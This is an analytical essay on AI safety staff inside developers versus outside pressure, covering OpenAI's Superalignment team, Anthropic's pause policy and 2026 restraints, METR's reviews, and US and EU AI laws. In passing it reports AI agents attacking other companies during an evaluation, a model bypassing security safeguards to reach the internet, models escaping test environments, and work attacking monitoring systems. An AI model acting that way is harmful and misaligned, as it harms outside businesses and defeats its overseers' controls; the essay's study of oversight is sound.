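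### Who works with whom, and whom they trust

Network studies examine researchers' behaviour rather than their stated views. The largest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to sort the papers into AI safety and AI ethics, then examined who had co-written papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

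Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the fields depended on a few people. The top 1% of authors, ranked by number of co-authors, lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authorship connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, as happens in most research, and little of it from conflict between the fields. The separation was also incomplete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the sample had written on both subjects.

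Roytburg and Miller studied safety and ethics, so their results don't directly cover the divide between safety researchers who work inside companies and those who oppose them. A similar study could examine that divide by labelling authors with their employers. It would also need to cover online posts and company reports, where much safety research appears and which Roytburg and Miller left out. It would still miss campaigners who don't write papers. A record of job moves between developers, nonprofits and government would probably be more revealing, since someone who changes sides may never write a paper with anyone on the other side.

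Scholars who described the field's culture in 2024 identified four channels through which its ideas spread: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. People who join a developer and people who campaign against it often use the same channels, as the arguments on LessWrong show. Surveyors use them too, so a survey that recruits through a forum will miss people who share the field's concerns but don't use the forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual world, the field avoided some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

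The field may have lost one strength, the independent checking of results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie was the only rater, and with so small a sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, such checks are clearly not routine. When the author works at a developer and the model is secret, outsiders have to take much of the research on trust, so how much they trust the company will affect what they believe about its findings.

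Shared funding also connects the field. In a survey at a meeting of effective altruist organisations, respondents rated how far their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events. This gives some support to critics who say the main funder shapes what others work on, but it doesn't show that anyone treated Anthropic leniently as a result.

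### Two groups or a continuous spread

The existing studies cannot show whether safety researchers form two groups or are spread out between extremes. If there were two groups, many researchers would want to work with the companies, many would want to stop them, and few would fall in between. Detecting this pattern would require asking the same people several questions about strategy and publishing all their answers together. Most of the studies included one relevant question or none.

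The few available distributions look more like a spread than two separate groups. Voters in the forum poll covered most of the range from light regulation to a permanent ban, with no obvious gap between those who wanted a pause and those who did not. But the pollster had arranged 21 policies in a single line and told people to average their views, which would tend to move anyone with mixed opinions towards the middle. At the 2026 summit, estimates of existential risk were most often between 20% and 29%, with a long tail above that and a smaller cluster at 50% or more. Nine of the 59 respondents put the risk at 70% or higher. They might be the beginning of a second group, but one defined by its estimate of the risk rather than by its strategy.

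There is better evidence that people combine views from the two supposed camps. AE Studio's respondents wanted a slowdown but accepted research that might speed AI up, and some of Axios's sources wanted the companies they worked for to stop training models. Such combinations could still be unusual among the most influential people, whom none of these surveys sampled properly.

Company staff are the hardest people to survey and the most important. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests asking them whether they would stop capabilities work for some months if enough colleagues at every frontier developer promised to do the same. Their answers would measure conviction better than a signature that commits them to nothing, and show why some would refuse, whether out of loyalty, fear or a belief that a pause would be useless.

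The proposal's author has no safe way to carry it out. The surveyors would have to confirm that each respondent works at a developer without the developer finding out, and even checking a work email address carries some risk. Respondents could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Staff at Chinese companies might face worse than dismissal. METR's evaluators may be better placed to run the survey, at least at Anthropic, because they already work among its staff and would not need to ask for proof of employment.

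## What safety staff have changed inside the developers

Surveys can show what safety staff want from their employers, and the companies' record since 2023 offers some evidence of whether they get it. In each case it helps to know what the company promised, what it did, what it gave up to do it, and whether it would have done much the same without its safety staff. The last is the hardest to establish, because companies announce decisions but seldom publish the arguments behind them.

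### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

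*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an Interconnects essay from later that year, blames the cost of frontier models. It says OpenAI could have spared something like 20% of its computing power for safety for most of its history, but could not keep its promise to do so once competition and investment grew. By then OpenAI was raising another $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. The essay argues that a developer can raise the money it needs only if it looks normal to traditional investors or already belongs to a very rich company.

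Few safety researchers will be better placed than this team, which had a public promise from the company, a defined share of its resources and a founder in charge. The team still could not make the company keep its promise. Seniority and a published commitment are evidently not enough when nobody outside the company can enforce the commitment.

OpenAI also apparently had little trouble raising money after the team's leaders resigned in public. This weakens the complaint that safety teams help a company by making it look responsible, since fundraising should have been harder if investors had needed that reassurance. But it also suggests that safety staff have little leverage, because a threat to resign has little force if the company can lose them with so little harm. OpenAI did lose some talent to a competitor when Leike went to Anthropic.

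The Interconnects essay expresses doubt that leaving helps, because each new company takes longer to catch up with the established ones, and a safer ChatGPT would do more good than a perfectly safe model that nobody uses. It recommends that these researchers stay, even though accepting less influence is emotionally hard, and seriously suggests that some of them join Google. Leike's experience counts against this advice, because he had stayed until he lost the argument.

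OpenAI also had strict non-disparagement contracts, which stopped former staff from criticising it. Outsiders may therefore never have heard about some earlier disputes, including any that the safety staff won.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards had not kept up with what the models could do. This was the closest any voluntary promise came to the halt that campaigners wanted.

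The policy affected what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A company without such a policy might have waited for proof. Other developers adopted similar policies, but Anthropic's example was only one of several causes. METR had introduced the idea, and governments collected the developers' promises at Seoul.

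The promise to pause did not last. Some critics had warned years earlier that the policy never strictly required a pause, and they did not expect Anthropic to make one. Anthropic revised the policy several times, and in February 2026 it made the promise conditional on its position relative to competitors. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, quoting Axios, reports that the company would now hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". According to TBPN Digest (2026), Anthropic could release a model it had classified as dangerous if competitors had already released comparably risky ones. Both sources are short news digests, so the policy's actual conditions may be narrower than they suggest.

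Anthropic cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. It said it remained committed to "industry leading safety standards" and published a "frontier safety roadmap" at the same time. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that stops alone does not protect anyone from its rivals' models. But the new promise applies only when Anthropic is well ahead and would lose least by pausing, so it lapses in a close race, when developers will be most tempted to neglect safety, according to the race models. Anthropic itself also judges how large its lead is.

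Anthropic probably gave up very little by making the original promise. As far as outsiders know, it never halted a training run because of the promise before withdrawing it. If some recruits chose Anthropic because of the promise, as Amodei's theory of the race to the top implies, the company benefited from it, though those recruits had no way to make Anthropic keep it.

Without safety-minded founders and staff, Anthropic would presumably never have made the promise. So insiders can take credit for a written commitment that lasted two and a half years, the safeguards that came with it and some of the imitation by rivals. But they could not keep its most demanding part in place until the company needed it.

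### Scores for keeping promises

Two cases are too few to judge an industry. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments to the White House that date from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

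These scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so a developer that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero for doing so. OpenAI's first place is another reason to read the scores cautiously, because it came the year after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI lost no points for breaking its promise of computing power, which was not among the eight commitments. The scores also cannot separate the work of safety staff from that of the lawyers and communications staff who help a company document its compliance.

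METR's reviews of Anthropic are less comprehensive but more revealing. METR has published reviews of the company's risk reports since October 2025, starting with one on sabotage, the danger that a model might undermine its own developer. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report. The updated review anticipated changes that METR expected the company to make to the public version.

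In these cases it is fairly clear who did what. An outsider found faults that Anthropic's staff had missed or had not fixed. The staff also deserve some credit, because Anthropic had no legal duty to let anyone look.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. He did not say in those remarks how long the resulting pause in OpenAI's training lasted. OpenAI held back training again in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation.

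After its agents attacked other businesses in July, OpenAI stopped to find out why, as almost any company would have done even without a safety team. Safety staff may have influenced how long it stopped and what it changed before resuming, but nothing public shows this. The September incident suggests that whatever OpenAI fixed after July was not enough.

OpenAI halted its training twice in a few months, two years after it dissolved the team that was supposed to prepare for such dangers. This shows that a serious incident can quickly lead a company to take a step that years of internal argument had not brought about. But OpenAI still employed other safety researchers, so it is unclear whether a company without any would halt.

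### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Safety staff can also try to change a company by leaving it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September, the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years at Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. News outlets around the world covered the story the next day. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

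Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interest, particularly since the company was about to sell shares to the public. He told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Few companies have a senior employee who would publicly agree with such an accusation. Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic's safety staff can speak freely, but it also means that years of work by some of the field's best-known researchers had not produced a plan he considered adequate.

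Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his first essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, dates the commitment to 12 September. The resignation is unlikely to have caused it. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Companies do not usually negotiate a deal of that size in ten days. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for almost a year.

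Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay or how strongly he worded it. Amodei explained the essay by citing faster AI progress and his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face. His silence about Coxon proves little, because a chief executive has reason not to credit a critic who has just resigned. But Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September, before the resignation, that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety.

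Coxon continued as a campaigner. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

Eleven days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced the largest set of voluntary restraints Anthropic had yet adopted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, separates what the company had already done from what was still in progress. The table shows the status of these measures in early December.

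| Measure | Progress | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed at least six weeks, from November to January | Under way; Anthropic may extend it | Embedded evaluators, if they see records of computing power |
| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days | Adopted as an experiment; applies when such a model finishes training | Embedded evaluators, with the same records |
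| Staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Dozens moved; more than 100 others moving | Embedded evaluators and the staff themselves |
| Embedded evaluators | Commitment on 12 September; METR's access began by 15 October | The evaluators, who can publish |
| General release of new frontier models paused until misuse classifiers improve | In force; some launches late | The public can see releases, but not the standard for resuming |

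The delay in training and the pause in releases affect different models, though some news reports confused the two. The delay holds back a model that does not exist yet, while the pause keeps finished models from the public until Anthropic improves the software that detects misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. That restriction is more relevant to loss of control than a delayed launch is, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside uses it.

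The transfers may prove the most important measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the dozens who had already moved came mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and would stay in their new jobs indefinitely. The next hundred included several senior leaders of the teams that build the models. A hundred people is roughly 2% of Anthropic's employees, by LinkedIn's count. It must be a larger share of the researchers who can do this work, though Anthropic has not said how large.

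Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell whether that number is reassuring without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

The measures leave Anthropic a lot of freedom. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and Lifland estimates that the training delay gains even less time.

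### What the measures cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled by it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The week before, they had fallen below their initial offering price of $83.

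A single day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend. If investors did reward the delay, they may value a careful reputation, in which case rivals have a reason to copy Anthropic and the race to the top works to some degree. Or they may have judged that the delay would hardly slow the company down.

The delay may also have cost Anthropic little ground against OpenAI, its closest rival. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. The commenter also thought Chinese developers were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to distil.

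Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be foolish to risk its reputation for so little. The replies are plausible, but they address only outright deception. Anthropic could have moved an already planned gap by a week or two and described the whole gap as a delay, and employees would have had little to expose.

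### Whether anyone can check

Embedded evaluators are the best hope of answering such questions. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Besides METR, it is working with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It has also begun talks with Hugging Face.

METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By the end of November Anthropic had also said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A company that alone decides when it has reached a threshold can delay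 that decision, and METR's review made delay harder.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR says it has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though readers cannot see what was removed.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026)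 that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, is not backed by government penalties.

The November review partly answers this, since METR, despite its social ties, contradicted Anthropic. It does not address the point about power, because even though METR could report that Anthropic had broken the 14-day rule, Anthropic could still shorten the rule to seven days.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, yet it has entered a programme with Accenture worth at least $2 billion in total. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work. Until there are, a reader cannot tell from the term "embedded evaluator" how independent the evaluator is.

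None of the evaluators had published a check of the November measures by early December, which is unsurprising so soon after the announcement. The first useful reports would include when Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining and how it used the computing power in the meantime.

### Insiders or incidents

Defenders of working inside the companies can point out that Anthropic acted before it had to. METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic made its conditional offer to pause before the attack too. On this reading, safety-minded staff had prepared the measures and persuaded their managers of the danger, and OpenAI then followed Anthropic's example on evaluators.

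The rival explanation is that Anthropic was responding to events. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments in a series of incidents. More than a thousand employees signed a petition, and Coxon's warning reached a very large audience. Johnson describes the November midterm elections as defined in part by a backlash against AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. A company that expects a strict law has good reasons to adopt milder rules early. One LessWrong commenter noticed that Anthropic's delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office.

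Anthropic's own record favours the second explanation. In February 2026 the company weakened its promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily delayed a model. It had the same chief executive and largely the same safety staff both times, so the presence of committed insiders cannot explain the change by itself. The incidents, the public alarm, the election and a sharp acceleration in AI research all came between the two decisions. The insiders may have learned something in that time, as Amodei says he did, but what they learned came largely from those events.

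Insiders get more credit when the companies are compared with each other. Google faced the same public and the same prospect of new laws as Anthropic, and its models had also escaped from tests. Yet on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model. OpenAI, for its part, measured its agreements with evaluators against the weaker promise in the White House accord. The accord alone might have led Anthropic to do about as much as OpenAI did. If so, the extra access Anthropic gave evaluators roughly measures what its own staff added.

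The events of 2026 probably explain why the companies acted when they did, though insiders probably shaped much of what Anthropic chose to do. Managers who suddenly want to look careful need something to announce, and Anthropic had staff who had worked on evaluators and waiting periods and knew METR well. Shlegeris describes the work of moderates in a similar way.

It also means the two explanations overlap. Much of the public alarm came from insiders, including Coxon, the signers of the petition and the employees who told Axios about their fears over unreleased models. They influenced their employers partly by speaking to the public. Coxon could write his posts only because he had worked at Anthropic, but he had to leave to publish them.

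### Why the record has no control group

It is hard to measure what safety staff achieve at a company like Anthropic, because there is no similar company without safety staff to compare it with. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in size, ownership, products and leadership. Safety researchers also choose to work at companies that already seem willing to listen, so a careful company with many safety staff may have been careful before they arrived.

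The companies also affect each other, which makes it harder to measure the influence of safety staff by comparing companies. Safety staff publish their methods, change jobs and set examples that rivals copy. If OpenAI adopts a safeguard because Anthropic did, Anthropic's staff have succeeded, but comparing the two companies will show no difference. The race may spread harm in the same way, since Anthropic's progress can make OpenAI hurry.

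The incidents affected nearly all the companies within a few months, as did the same elections and acceleration in research. Nobody can observe how any one company would have behaved without these events.

The public evidence is also a biased sample, because companies announce the safeguards they adopt but not the ones they reject. Outsiders do not learn when an employee quietly talks a manager out of a reckless release, or tries and fails. Mowshowitz replies to Amodei's list of costly choices that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced into a decision by circumstances that are not obvious from outside. A list written by the company does not show how often each of these happens.

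Even without a second Anthropic for comparison, safety staff could provide better evidence of their influence by writing down what they are asking for and how likely they think managers are to agree, then letting an embedded evaluator compare those requests with later decisions. If managers regularly adopted proposals before an incident or a bill made them attractive, safety staff would have a strong claim to influence. The evaluator could also record which proposals managers refused, and why.

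A simpler test will come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it does so while OpenAI and Google keep training, and METR confirms that the standard was not met, that would be the clearest case so far of a developer losing ground to competitors because of its own caution. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard Anthropic applied and whether anyone on its safety staff objected.

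## What outside pressure and law have achieved

Anthropic set its own 14-day waiting period and can shorten it at any time, but a law could remove that choice. Supporters of outside limits say that campaigners can win such laws and that the laws will restrain developers. Since 2024, legislators in the United States and Europe have partly tested both claims.

### SB 1047 and the split among people who wanted a law

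In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to send their plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled.

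The bill's sponsors included the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety and a youth group, Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Most of the companies did not support it. Google and Meta sent Wiener their objections, and OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI instead, as ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, similarly argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also opposed the bill, because they saw substantial problems with its basic design even after late amendments that they welcomed.

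Anthropic took a position between the sponsors and the other developers. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The original text let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted the state to wait until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and then to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding liability. It also opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators narrowed the power to sue and dropped the agency, though they kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. In a letter of 21 August to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between its own version and the original. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

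The safety groups and Anthropic both wanted a law about catastrophic risk but disagreed about when the state should be able to act. Amodei's complaint that the science of testing models was too new is a reasonable objection to detailed rules. But the threat of a lawsuit afterwards is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because the company could not pay the damages, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Anthropic's amendments may have helped the bill get through the legislature, but they made it less useful against the danger the company's founders worried about most.

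The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message (California Governor's Office, 2024), he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He also thought a law covering only large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

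Later events have weakened both of the main objections. Newsom's complaint that the bill covered only large models can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The federal rules that OpenAI and the Chamber preferred still did not exist more than two years after the veto.

### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended making developers more transparent. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he had vetoed SB 1047. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.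 The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

SB 53 neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down nor makes them liable for a catastrophe. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a similar agreement with the federal government.

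New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried at the time that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

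Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws and concludes that requiring transparency is the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Officials can also hold a company to a commitment it has published.

SB 53 can hold a developer only to its current commitment. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. It allowed this because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

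The attack on Hugging Face, the most alarming loss of control to date, exposed another gap in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke this and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation and hurt nobody, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

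### Stronger duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

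These duties almost did not make it into the Act. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that campaigned to keep the duties in the law. The final Act made them binding, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Bengio led the experts who drafted the code's chapter on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

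The code usually expects a company to bring in independent evaluators, which California and New York do not require. But signing it is optional, and a company that does not sign can try to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so it has had only a few months to enforce them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

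### Attempts to override the states

Much of the effort in Congress has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The California Attorney General's Office sent several letters to congressional leaders opposing the ban, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans tried to revive the idea that November. That attempt also failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

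In 2026 legislators began to offer safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

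Obernolte introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's requirements, which grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and regular assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill would set national standards so that companies do not face different rules in each state.

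By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would override state AI laws and that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

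The negotiators did not publish a text. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill. Two weeks later the main talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November elections, which frustrated him. He had himself cancelled an earlier committee session to concentrate on child safety.

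President Trump is a further obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to his opposition to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States could not pause because China would not. After the elections, McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected the new Congress to make AI rules a priority and the administration to resist. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the veto threat in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* because it gave legislators a reason to write lighter rules.

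The FRONTIER Act was still pending in early December. Like every unfinished bill, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until 2029, any federal law will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### What companies ask for in public and in private

OpenAI has argued for national rules since the fight over SB 1047. While Congress passes nothing, opposing state laws in favour of a federal one has the same effect as opposing regulation altogether, even though a company may sincerely prefer one set of rules to fifty. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's 2026 framework dealt with preemption in much more detail than with testing, which makes the company's opposition to state laws harder to excuse.

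In September 2026, Bores wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory independent audits in Massachusetts and other states. He is not a neutral witness, because OpenAI's president had helped pay for a campaign against him. In the same article, OpenAI did not address audits in its reply, but said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy on publicly reporting serious incidents.

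Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. If Bores is right, OpenAI accepts outside scrutiny that it arranges itself but resists scrutiny it could not end. The independent audits in the FRONTIER Act would be a good test of this. They would not vary from state to state, so a company that wants national rules should be willing to support them.

Anthropic's record on preemption is more mixed. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument", and proposed a national transparency standard instead. A year later Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strict. The draft bill that leaked in October 2026 would have preempted a significant part of state law, and in November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic has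 never supported preemption with nothing in return, but it has changed its conditions several times and asked for less in private than in public.

### Campaign money and the tactics of safety groups

Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a network that supports candidates who want safety rules.

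The two groups fought hardest over Bores himself, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher despite about $19 million of spending on his behalf, according to Leicht in *The Flood*. The race is poor evidence about the effect of campaign spending, because Lasher was the favourite from the start. Leicht thinks the fight made Bores better known, but also showed other politicians that taking any position on AI could lead to millions of dollars of spending against them. He says congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid the subject.

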